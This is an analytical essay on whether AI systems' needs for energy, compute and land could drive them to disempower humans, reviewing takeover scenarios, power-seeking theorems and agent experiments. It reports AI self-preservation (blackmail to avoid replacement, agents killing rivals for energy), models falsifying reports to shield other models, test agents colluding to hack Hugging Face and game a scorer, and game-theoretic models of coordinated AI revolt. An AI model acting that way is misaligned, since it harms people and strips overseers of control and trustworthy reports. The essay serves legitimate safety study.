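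A few dozen powerful people need very little farmland. Davidson suggests that, at worst, they could wait in a bunker during fierce competition above ground and still control their AI systems' resources afterwards. Some people would then still hold power, but nearly everyone could have lost the land that feeds them.

Kulveit answered that owning something on paper isn't the same as controlling it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has hardly any say in how it is spent. Another participant objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since one was executed and another deposed. A defender of the paper added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but in a world without wages almost everyone would be like a pensioner, who may starve if she loses her pension.

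The history of the monarchy also suggests that people fight over power when they see it shifting. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this his main criticism of gradual scenarios, which he says include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down, such as political movements and changes in public opinion. He thinks the mere expectation of powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the AI arrives. His criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that automated police and armies could make protest ineffective. But neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong the resistance would be before that happened. The conflicts Jedlička expects could also speed up automation as well as stop it, since wars have often advanced technology.

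### When machines become the customers

Davidson doubts that competition alone would lead to AI systems owning property. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine people giving AI systems property out of sympathy. ("Omnicide" means the killing of all or almost all humans.) In one scenario, robots become common as helpers and friends, and many people come to believe that the robots have feelings. Some countries grant them legal rights, and from 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons. They soon make and buy most of the world's goods, so the biggest industries are those in which robots serve robots.

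Farming then pays less than covering the same land with solar panels. People have little money to buy food and too few votes to protect the farms. Some protest violently, and machines kill them. Most of the rest starve within a few years after farming ends. Critch and Tsimerman class this as unintentional because nobody sets out to destroy humanity, though the killing of the protesters is clearly deliberate. They offer the story as a possibility to avoid, and its dates are not forecasts.

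Another of their scenarios ends with intentional killing. AI systems that already rule the world secretly build a self-contained economy that can run without people. They then harvest the living world, including the remaining humans, as fuel and building material for a new generation of carbon-based AI. These machines can use human bodies because they are more like living things than silicon chips are. So sharing more needs with machines wouldn't necessarily make people safer.

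Both scenarios depend on self-sufficient machines, and such machines could be dangerous even while people still gave them orders. In a third scenario, robotics companies have fleets of robots by 2029 that can mine, manufacture and build more robots. The companies no longer need the outside economy, and some end up at war with their own governments. One company's human leaders grow desperate, vaccinate their staff and release a lethal pathogen.

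## Does needing energy and compute make an AI want them?

In these stories, machines take land and power because it is profitable, or because living things get in the way of goals that AI systems already have. The fourth step of the argument is the more general claim that AI systems would have an interest in more electricity and chips because they run on them. But a machine can run on electricity without wanting it, as a mine pump does.

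Omohundro and Bostrom think that whether an AI wants the energy and compute it needs depends on whether it has a goal, since almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. They argued for this informally, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved part of it as a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

### A robot at a fork

A hypothetical robot faces two doors. One leads to a cupboard, where it would shut down for good. The other leads to a workshop with two benches, and it could stay at either one forever. Its goal gives a score to the cupboard and to each bench. The robot aims for the highest average score over an endless future, so only the place where it ends up matters.

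Suppose the scores are 1, 2 and 3, which can be assigned in six ways. In two of the six, the cupboard has the 3 and the robot shuts itself down. In the other four, one of the benches has the 3, so the robot enters the workshop. Someone who knew nothing about the robot's goal should therefore expect it to avoid shutdown two times out of three. With 99 benches, it would be 99 times out of 100. This holds even if the robot doesn't fear shutdown, because it is off in only one of the possible states, so its highest-scoring state is probably one of the many in which it stays on.

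Turner and colleagues similarly define power as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If each place gets a random score between 0 and 1, the cupboard averages 1/2. The workshop averages 2/3 because from there the robot can pick the better of two scores.

The theorem extends this count to more complicated worlds. If we shuffle any goal's scores among the states of the world in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled goals will favour the branch with more options as the branch with fewer, on two conditions. First, the larger branch must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that if we relabelled the states, the agent could do everything there that it could do in the smaller branch. Second, the agent must have no other way into either branch.

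The robot also has to care about the distant future. If it cared only about the next moment, it would compare the cupboard with the workshop's entrance, and each would be equally likely to score higher.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened the result. In one small example, they showed that at least three-quarters of shuffled goals favour avoiding shutdown, up from the earlier minimum of half. They suggest that in a game as rich as Pac-Man, perhaps only one goal in a million would make dying immediately the best choice. They also extended the argument to agents that don't find the best possible plan, as long as changing some setting can point the agent at a different target.

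Keeping options open isn't always the best choice, though. Suppose a car on a one-way street can park in any of five places, the last of them in a scrapyard. Staying at the first place keeps all five available, but if goals rank the places at random, only one goal in five favours parking there. Four in five still favour parking somewhere other than the scrapyard.

The theorem does connect an AI's needs with its interests. An AI without electricity is as inactive as one its operators have switched off, so most of the goals in the count give it a reason to protect its supply, though not necessarily to enlarge it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

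### From possible goals to actual ones

Developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a goal that creates no bad incentives. Their theorem also applies only to an agent that always acts optimally in a finite world it can see completely, and no trained system meets those conditions. In training, developers use reward as a signal to adjust a network, and the finished network may not pursue that reward at all.

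The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorem supports predictions of catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So anyone predicting disaster has to show both that power would be useful to AI systems and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks the theorem mostly explains why an AI already trying to take over would resist being switched off, but leaves open why it would try to take over.

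Thorstad's best counterexample replaces the shutdown state with a place he calls Dreamland. Suppose the robot's cupboard contains 1,000 harmless dreams about counting sheep, and the robot can move freely among them but never leave. If we count as before, the highest score is in one of the dreams 1,000 times out of 1,002, so nearly every goal favours going into the cupboard. If that reasoning is right, developers can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if any sensible agent would see the dreams as much the same, the reasoning fails, and we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either. Thorstad leans towards the second view.

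The second answer is more plausible, but it doesn't remove the reason to stay on. A robot that wants to win chess games has no use for the dreams, however many there are. It prefers the workshop because the chessboard is there, so its preference comes from what its goal is about. If another robot would win just as many games in its place, the first would have no reason to avoid the cupboard.

So it matters which goals training produces. Thorstad expects well-trained systems to have fairly decent goals. He points out that his willingness to help an old lady at a crossing is not a lucky accident, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. He accepts that training sometimes goes wrong, and gives the example of an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It came to value keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He notes that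 this was a very simple system, and that any current language model could explain the mistake.

The keys are still a worrying example because they were a resource. The agent needed them only to open chests, but training led it to pursue them for their own sake. If developers trained an AI on thousands of tasks in which extra computing power always helped, it might come to value computing power in the same way. Needing computing power would then lead directly to wanting it. This is speculative, but it doesn't require the AI to reason about its own survival.

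Even an AI that liked to keep its options open might want people around. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

### Whether anything is at stake for an AI

A more basic objection is that today's AI systems have no needs of their own. An animal short of water feels thirsty and looks for a drink. A chatbot normally has no information about its server's temperature or the state of the power grid, so it answers the same way even when the building is about to lose electricity.

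The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio connect feelings with homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body within the limits it can survive. They suggest that a machine that had to maintain its own homeostasis might come to care about what it did. The biologist Johannes Jaeger is more sceptical, arguing that living things are agents because they build and maintain themselves, which algorithms don't do.

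*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes today's coding and research agents as "sophisticated automation, not autonomy". People give these agents their tasks and judge the results, whereas an autonomous agent would judge its actions by whether they helped it keep existing.

Morris argues the opposite, counting self-preservation among the behaviours that distinguish intelligent systems in general, including slime moulds, economies and AI. But we can't predict much about what an AI would do from a definition that broad. A stock market that recovers after a crash is regulating itself in a sense, and nobody expects it to compete for more electricity. Morris argues more convincingly that safety depends on how a system behaves, which we can study without settling whether it is conscious.

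An AI with nothing at stake could still do harm if it pursued a goal effectively. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an agent that cares only about the reward for its task. Suppose the agent earns one unit of reward per step, values each later step 1% less than the one before, and has a 1% chance of being shut down at every step. If it cooperates, it can expect rewards worth about 50 units. If it first spends a step removing the off switch, it can expect 99 units minus whatever else it loses by doing so. It therefore gains by removing the switch unless those other losses exceed about 49 units. This result doesn't require the agent to value its own existence, but the model assumes that the attempt always succeeds and that the agent doesn't mind harming people, so it doesn't show how likely this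 behavior is.

It still matters whether an AI has needs of its own. An AI that wants electricity only to complete a task has no reason to want it once the task is done, but an AI that wanted to keep existing would always have a use for it.

### Agents that have to find energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested language models in a simulated world where energy is scarce. The world is a 30-by-30 grid based on a 1990s simulation called Sugarscape. An agent uses two units of energy when it moves and one when it stays put. It gains 50 units when it reaches an energy source, and it dies if it runs out. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

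In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. Neither could last much more than 20 turns, and killing the other could at most double that. In a separate test, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from the north. The route was sometimes safe and sometimes crossed a poison zone that the agent knew would kill it.

| Model | Killed the other agent | Killed it when told this was a game | Followed the treasure instruction: safe route | Followed it through poison |
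|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that language models have survival instincts, probably learned from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. They also say that larger models are more aggressive. The table only weakly supports either claim. Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are larger than some of the others. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. The models that always walked into the poison were also among the larger ones. Those that refused may have been protecting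 themselves, or they may have avoided dying only because it would stop them from collecting the treasure.

There were also probably only six trials of each kind, since every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials normally and in one of six after the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." A difference at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

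If the effect is real, it is evidence against a fixed instinct, because the agents needed energy just as much in the game version and only the description had changed. The researchers hadn't told the agents to survive, but had told them they would die without energy and could kill others to get it. In the two-agent test, the agents had nothing else to do. GPT-4o may have been continuing the story the way such stories usually go. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the agents had real goals or were matching patterns.

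How much energy was enough depended on the model. When food was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, agents running on GPT-4.1 mini stayed near the food, while those running on GPT-4o kept exploring. In another test, agents running on GPT-4o mini multiplied exponentially over 200 steps, although nobody had told them to reproduce. The researchers used only this model because the growing population became too expensive to run. The agents had information about the 150 units of simulated energy each copy required, but not about the real computing bill.

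### When the instructions supply the motive

In *The Energy Society* (2026), Hansen, Tonini and colleagues tied survival more closely to real computing. Five agents, each running on a small language model, lost energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, and larger models lost more per token. A model of size 4 lost about 30 units per thousand tokens, and a model of size 9 lost about 45. Agents gained energy by answering quiz questions, and a correct answer to a hard question gave them 800 units.

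These agents sought energy because their instructions made survival their main motivation and told each one to maximize its own energy. In another version, Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximize the group's total energy instead. Some then gave energy away to restart others, and a few shut themselves down by doing so. The agents needed energy as much as before, but they used it according to the new goal.

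Other experimenters build the pressure to survive into the rules. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), agents use up between two and seven units of food per turn, depending on the experiment, and die if they run out. *TerraLingua* (2026) shows agents how much energy and lifetime they have left. One agent, called being11, kept taking energy from being14, which took some back "in self-defense". Being11 then started a log of the thefts.

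*Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that works properly under normal conditions but misbehaves when it learns that its company will dismiss it after repeated losses. The researchers link this misbehaviour to a self-preservation trait that they can identify in the model's internal activity, and they think developers could use the trait to detect and reduce such behaviour. If they are right, developers can weaken an AI's concern for its own survival even though it still needs electricity.

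Developers can also strengthen that concern. For *OpenLife*, the researchers modified an existing agent platform by removing its description of the agent as an assistant and a clause against self-preservation. They ran six agents on the open internet for about 12 weeks, each on a fixed budget, and treated running out of money as death. Early on, one agent called sami woke every five minutes, and dozens of unnecessary wake-ups each night used most of its daily budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. The agents mostly responded to shortages by saving, waiting or changing what they wrote, and the project eventually earned its first outside income.

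These agents did seek resources for themselves, because Masumori and colleagues had designed them to keep themselves going. The agents could also find out that they were part of an experiment on artificial life, and several discussed the research. The experiment shows that people can build an AI with an interest in its own upkeep, but not that the interest appears by itself.

Some evidence comes from outside such worlds. Developers of an agent called ROME reported that it diverted computing power during training. In safety tests by the AI company Anthropic, models have used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Both are closer to the feared behaviour than a fight over squares on a grid, but neither involved an AI trying to change the physical environment.

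The simulations can't settle that question, because their agents get energy from squares on a grid or correct quiz answers, and taking it doesn't use up farmland or warm the air. *OpenLife* took place in the real world, but its agents needed money. A better test would give an agent an ordinary task, with no mention of survival, and a way to get more computing power by using land or water that people depended on.

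### What models say about harming people

Models sometimes describe what they would do if a goal conflicted with human survival. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, it refused and answered that it would aim to save lives and not cause unnecessary harm. He takes this as evidence that language models understand more than the literal wording of a goal.

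He did so in a single conversation with GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best model available. GPT-4o agents also killed most often in the two-agent test. Simulated agents aren't people, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a model's answer to a direct question is a poor predictor of what it will do when its own energy is running out.

Thorstad's question also included the harm. An AI buying electricity for a growing company might never face a question like that. It would decide whether to lease one more field for solar panels, and losing one field would hardly affect anyone's food.

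## Would shared needs make AIs allies or rivals?

An AI that leases a field for solar panels keeps it from other AIs as well as from farmers. Electricity and chips are rival goods, meaning that one user's use prevents another's, so two AIs with the same needs compete for them. Ecologists expect species that share a niche to compete too, as Gause's two species of *Paramecium* did. People have no personal use for some of what AIs need, such as high-bandwidth memory, so by that reasoning an AI's closest competitors would be other AIs.

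Suppose ten equally powerful AIs evenly share the 280 terawatts (TW) that solar farms on the world's barren land could supply, or 28 TW each. If they cleared all cropland and pasture together, they would gain another 480 TW, or 48 TW each. If one of them instead seized the supplies of the other nine, it would gain 252 TW, more than five times as much, without taking any farmland. This comparison leaves out how hard either would be, and people might be much easier to push aside than nine powerful AIs. But needing the same things gives AIs a reason to fight each other as well as us. Even if they cleared the farmland together, they would still have to agree on how to divide it.

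Rivalry among AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people. In a story by Critch and Tsimerman, governments program fleets of drones to attack automatically when another country crosses certain lines. Each attack crosses another line. A country's machines keep fighting as its people die out, and the war kills almost everyone.

### What every AI could gain at once

Some benefits don't run out when more AIs enjoy them. If people lost the power to switch off or retrain AI systems, every AI that wanted to keep its present goals would gain, whether or not it had helped cause this. A planet better suited to machines would also benefit all of them, since cooler, cleaner air would help every data centre.

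Freedom from human control is the more plausible of these common interests. People, too, would welcome cleaner air and some cooling, while removing the oxygen to prevent rust would take far more effort than it was worth. The changes that threaten people most, such as covering farmland and heating the planet, would come from each AI using more energy for itself. The heat would also harm the AIs. If ten AIs shared that harm equally, one that added a terawatt would get all of the power but bear only a tenth of the harm. The AIs could therefore overheat the planet even if they had a common interest in restraint.

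Freedom from human control also has a drawback for any AI that isn't the strongest. The courts, police and power companies that restrain it also restrain its rivals. A small AI may keep its chips only because its owner has a legal right to them, and if people lost control, a larger AI could take them. Weak AIs would therefore have some reason to want people in charge, unless something else protected them.

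### Ten AIs and a threshold

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group may not act even when all its members want the same thing. If every member benefits from the group's success whether or not they helped, each does best by leaving the work to the others. The problem is worse in large groups, because each member's help makes less difference.

In an invented example, ten AIs would all like to be free of human control. An attempt succeeds if at least six join. Success gives each of the ten 5 units, including those that stayed out, and each AI that joins loses 2 units whether or not the attempt succeeds. Each AI cares only about its own total.

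| How many of the other nine join | Result for an AI that joins | Result for an AI that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Exactly 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 3 | 5 |

If nobody joins, nobody has a reason to start, because a lone rebel would lose 2 units and achieve nothing. Exactly six joining is also stable. Any of the six that dropped out would make the attempt fail and get 0 instead of 3, and any of the four outsiders that joined would get 3 instead of 5. No other number is stable, because each participant could save its 2 units by leaving. With seven or more, the attempt would still succeed without it, and with one to five, the attempt fails anyway.

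An AI therefore gains from joining only when its choice decides the result. Let p be the chance that exactly five of the other nine join. Joining brings the AI an expected gain of 5p and a loss of 2, so it is better off joining if 5p > 2, or if p is above 40%.

It is hard to get p that high without a plan. If the other nine decide independently, each with the same chance of joining, p reaches only about 26% at most, when that chance is five in nine. So ten AIs that all want the same thing but can't settle who should act would each do best to stay out.

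The AIs could agree on a list of six. Each would then turn up only if it thought the other five were more than 40% likely to all do so, which requires each to be at least 83% reliable. If success took 60 AIs out of 100, each would have to be more than 98% reliable, which fits Olson's point about large groups. Adding a spare member makes the problem worse. If each AI is 90% reliable, a member of a six-AI list has a 59% chance of being decisive. With seven on the list, that chance falls to 35%, which is below the 40% threshold, so no AI has a reason to turn up.

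### How people could change the result

People could punish failed attempts. Suppose they shut down or retrain any AI that takes part in one, and that this costs the AI 10 units. If P is the chance that the other five on the list turn up, joining now pays only if

5P − 2 − 10(1 − P) > 0

which means P must be above 80%. Each member would have to be about 96% reliable instead of 83%.

People could also reward AIs that report the plan or refuse to take part. This might work better than punishment, because a single report could be enough to stop the attempt. Each of the six would gain 3 units from a plan that is certain to succeed, so a reward of 4 would be enough for any of them to report it. If the punishment is also in place and P is 90%, taking part is worth only 1.5 units, and a reward of 2 would be enough. The four outsiders would need a larger reward, because they would gain 5 units from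 a success without doing anything.

All this depends on the AIs believing that people will deliver the promised rewards, and on people knowing what the AIs want. A misaligned AI may be hiding its goals, so its developers could offer it something it doesn't value. Rewards might also encourage AIs to invent plots to report. Punishment fails if people use it indiscriminately, since an AI that expects to be shut down anyway has little to lose by joining a plot.

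### What would bring AIs together, and what would divide them

The AIs would have a stronger incentive to join if they cared about one another's success, as copies of a single model might. If each valued the others' benefits as much as its own, being decisive would be worth 50 units instead of 5, and joining would be worthwhile whenever the chance of being decisive was above 4%. The AIs could then act together even without a list.

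Copies of an AI system don't automatically share a goal. Two copies of a robot that each want to win their own chess games are opponents when they play each other. Copies share a goal when they want the same outcome in the world, for example if both want a particular theorem proved and don't mind which of them proves it.

AIs could also agree on a list much faster than people could, and they might have better ways to make their promises believable. One AI might let another inspect its code, although nobody can yet read a large neural network's intentions from its weights. Two AIs can also make themselves depend on each other, so that neither gains by breaking the deal. Automated firms might bargain in similar ways, but over production instead of people's control of them.

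AIs with the same needs could still be rivals, because they have different owners, who compete and may give them opposing instructions. Their goals also differ, so a world that suited one misaligned AI might be useless to another. Running on different hardware doesn't reduce the competition much, because the same few factories make chips for rival companies. An AI that relies on people for power and spare parts could also lose from a successful revolt, since whatever it gained would be worthless to it if the electricity stopped.

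AIs that side with people can oppose the attempt as well as refuse to join it. Suppose that in the ten-AI game each loyal AI cancels the efforts of one rebel. With two loyal AIs, all eight others must join to keep a margin of six. With three, the attempt can't succeed even if all seven others join.

People might not stay united either. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, two AIs announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent but less than half of people accept them as a new government, some because they want to be on the winning side. A world war follows between the people who accept the AIs and those who don't. The first victims die in this war, which the AIs' supporters win.

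### The treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes two AIs joining forces against humanity. Agent-5, run by a fictional American company called OpenBrain, secretly pursues its own goals. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned and recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. The two have different goals and "aren't trivially allies", but in 2028 they agree to support each other against humans.

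In the scenario AI 2027, the leading American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both countries respond by setting up special zones where AI runs the factories, and by the end of 2028 these produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty that would replace them both with a single successor, Consensus-1. The governments believe it will serve everyone, but it actually combines the goals of the two AIs.

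By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. It then decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills them with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

The treaty depends on the two AIs being able to build a successor that reliably pursues the goals they agreed on. According to *AI 2027*, this is impossible today but will be easy once somebody has solved the technical problem of aligning a superintelligence. Each side also has to check that the other is making the replacement, and doing it gradually helps. If one side breaks the deal when the work is 30% complete, 30% of its infrastructure is already running treaty-compliant AIs, and it would have to fight them as well as its rival.

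The outcome also depends heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that only two AIs matter, so each knows it can't leave the job to someone else. The second is that people can't tell what Consensus-1 really wants. If they could, they might use the same technique to build an AI that kept its promises to them.

No alliance is left when the killing starts, because Consensus-1 is a single AI without a rival. The scenario explains how two AIs could come to act as one, but the last step is much like Bostrom's case of a lone superintelligence that wants more room. The two AIs make their deal because they would rather not fight each other and because humans stand in the way of both, not because both run on electricity.

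*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a follow-up from around the start of 2026 written with help from Kokotajlo's group, changes some of the assumptions. It gives OpenBrain two close American competitors, one of which has an AI, Elara-3, that is loyal to people. OpenBrain's misaligned AI lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy allies itself with China's leading AI. Each of these two would do best to cooperate until it could seize power alone and then betray the other, but the alliance lasts because neither is ever able to do so.

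The two allied AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and they care little about Earth. They offer to leave it alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 accepts on behalf of the United States and its friends. To enforce the deal, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, until a jointly designed AI can enforce it instead. So two AIs can unite against people and still leave them somewhere to live, if fighting looks risky enough and the AIs don't want Earth much. The author first tried an ending without such an enforcer, then one in which the enforcer upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The final scenario ended much like one version of *AI 2027*, and the author wondered whether this showed something about reality or just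 a lack of imagination.

### Shared resources among language models

Experiments with real language models show less impressive cooperation. In GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, five agents share a resource such as a lake holding 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then talk to one another. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes.

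The agents can therefore take 10 tonnes each every month forever. If they take 12 tonnes each, 40 tonnes remain and grow to 80. Another catch of the same size leaves 20 tonnes, which grow to 40, too little for a third. Only the most capable models sustained the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents overused the resource more often when the researchers didn't let them talk to each other. They did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone behaved as they did.

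The five agents in a run used the same language model, so being copies of one another didn't stop them from emptying the lake. The models date from 2024, and more capable ones might do better, but greater ability doesn't always help. In 2025, some of the same researchers tested models in a game where each player can pay into a common pool or keep its money and share the proceeds anyway. Some ordinary models cooperated well, while OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often took advantage of the others.

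In 2026, researchers also tested whether models would protect other models. In a typical experiment, a model has a job, such as grading another AI, and doing it honestly would get the other AI shut down. Some models falsified their reports or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect anyone. They may have been copying the way people in their training data cover for colleagues. An AI that will lie for another AI could be a useful ally to it. But models in these experiments rarely have to give up anything of their own, so the results can't show whether they would also share scarce chips.

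### The Hugging Face attack

The largest known case of AI agents acting together happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the break-in from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' own messages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

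OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using one particular flaw. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on these found they could leave one another messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. While the attack was growing, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

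The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to get more power or chips. They had found a way to work out the right answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group. Another AI classified these motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully. The scorer didn't in fact read transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

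Information about the scorer was a shared benefit, because one agent could use it without leaving less for the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents passed on discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances. They saw little sign of agents waiting for others to find the information, which is what Olson's argument suggests most would have done.

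The sacrifice was usually smaller than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests when it describes the agents as having "sacrificed their own". Agents recruiting volunteers looked for others with little computing budget left, and told some of them that the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then concluded that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. In the ten-AI game, this is like reducing what an AI loses by joining from 2 units to almost nothing, so that even a small chance of being decisive is enough to justify joining. An agent with more to lose behaved as Olson would expect. It had thought of one of the risky experiments, which others tried, but it cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it didn't want to endanger its score.

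The agents also got in each other's way when they had to share something. They overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to wait, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 started using cryptographic signatures, which prove who sent a message but not whether the sender will keep a promise. A few days before the attack, agents had overloaded the software store until it stopped working, which led OpenAI to start a security investigation.

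All of this is weak evidence about how AIs in general would behave. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model, and nearly all the rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They were taking the same test, and none of them lost anything when another agent passed. One researcher said the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases, which may explain much of why they helped each other. Two AIs from rival companies that both needed the same power station would have much less reason to cooperate.

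The Hugging Face attack is much better evidence about what copies of one model can do. Hundreds of them organized themselves within days, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". If a single company's model came to run most of the world's machines, an alliance among its copies could be dangerous even if no other AI joined.

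Any one of the agents could have ruined the plan by telling a human. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, and none that tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. One noted that there was no user to notify. A reward for reporting wouldn't have helped much in that case, because OpenAI would first have had to give the agents someone to tell.

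## Are these needs already met inside human institutions?

AI systems today get their power, cooling and chips through owners who sign contracts, apply for permits and connect to a grid, so they don't have to take any of this from people. For the agents that broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paid for the computing, technicians looked after the servers, and power companies supplied the electricity. Any growth would also depend on people, since a new data centre needs a landowner willing to sell, a lender, a chip supplier and an official who approves the plans.

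An AI that ruined human habitat would therefore ruin its own supplier. A post from the research group AI Impacts argues that if everyone on Earth suddenly died, the AI responsible would probably doom itself as well. The grid would fail without its operators. AI processors wear out, and much of the knowledge needed to replace them is in the heads of engineers, whose methods other organizations have found hard to copy.

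This is a good reply to the claim that today's machines would be better off without people. How long it remains one depends on how much of the work only people can do and whether they can refuse to do it.

### From the mine to Abilene

The developer Crusoe has built a large data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs computers for OpenAI. The chips are made from silicon, which manufacturers extract from rock and melt in crucibles of very pure quartz. Much of that quartz comes from a few mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. The copper in the campus's cables could come from Chile, the largest producer. Staff in Perth already direct driverless trucks at some Western Australian mines more than a thousand kilometres away, but a mechanic still has to go to a truck that breaks down.

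Chipmakers print the finest circuits with lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Each machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second to make light with a short enough wavelength. It weighs well over 100 tonnes and travels in dozens of containers, and ASML's engineers spend months installing it. In the Taiwanese factories that make most advanced AI chips, overhead vehicles carry the wafers from step to step, so workers seldom touch them and mostly diagnose and fix problems.

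Pilots and lorry drivers then move the chips to factories where workers fit them into racks. At Abilene, several thousand people poured concrete, laid pipes and pulled cable. Building sites are hard to automate because no two are quite alike.

Running the campus takes far fewer people. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Oracle had received six of the eight buildings, with a combined capacity of about 618 megawatts. Oracle's representatives say the project will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100. If the last two buildings match the others, the Tribune's figure works out to about one person for every eight megawatts. These people replace failed parts, repair leaks and monitor the cooling. Elsewhere, operators run the power stations, line crews repair the grid after storms,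 and controllers balance supply with demand.

AI depends on a very large number of people, but hardly any of them need to live near the finished data centre, so most of its neighbours can't stop it running by staying home from work.

### How long will machines need people?

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI systems could become self-sufficient and do all of this work themselves. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robots and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

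Much of their disagreement is about robots. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra suspects that these are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A robot may dance well and still crush what it picks up, because its hands have nothing like our sense of touch. He also worries about wear. Few companies will want a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down.

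Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years they will have made about ten million, which might be enough to run a lot of industry if they all still work. But if each robot lasts only a week, the tenth year's output will keep only about 100,000 working at a time. So Cotra could be right about how fast production grows but wrong about when machines can do without us.

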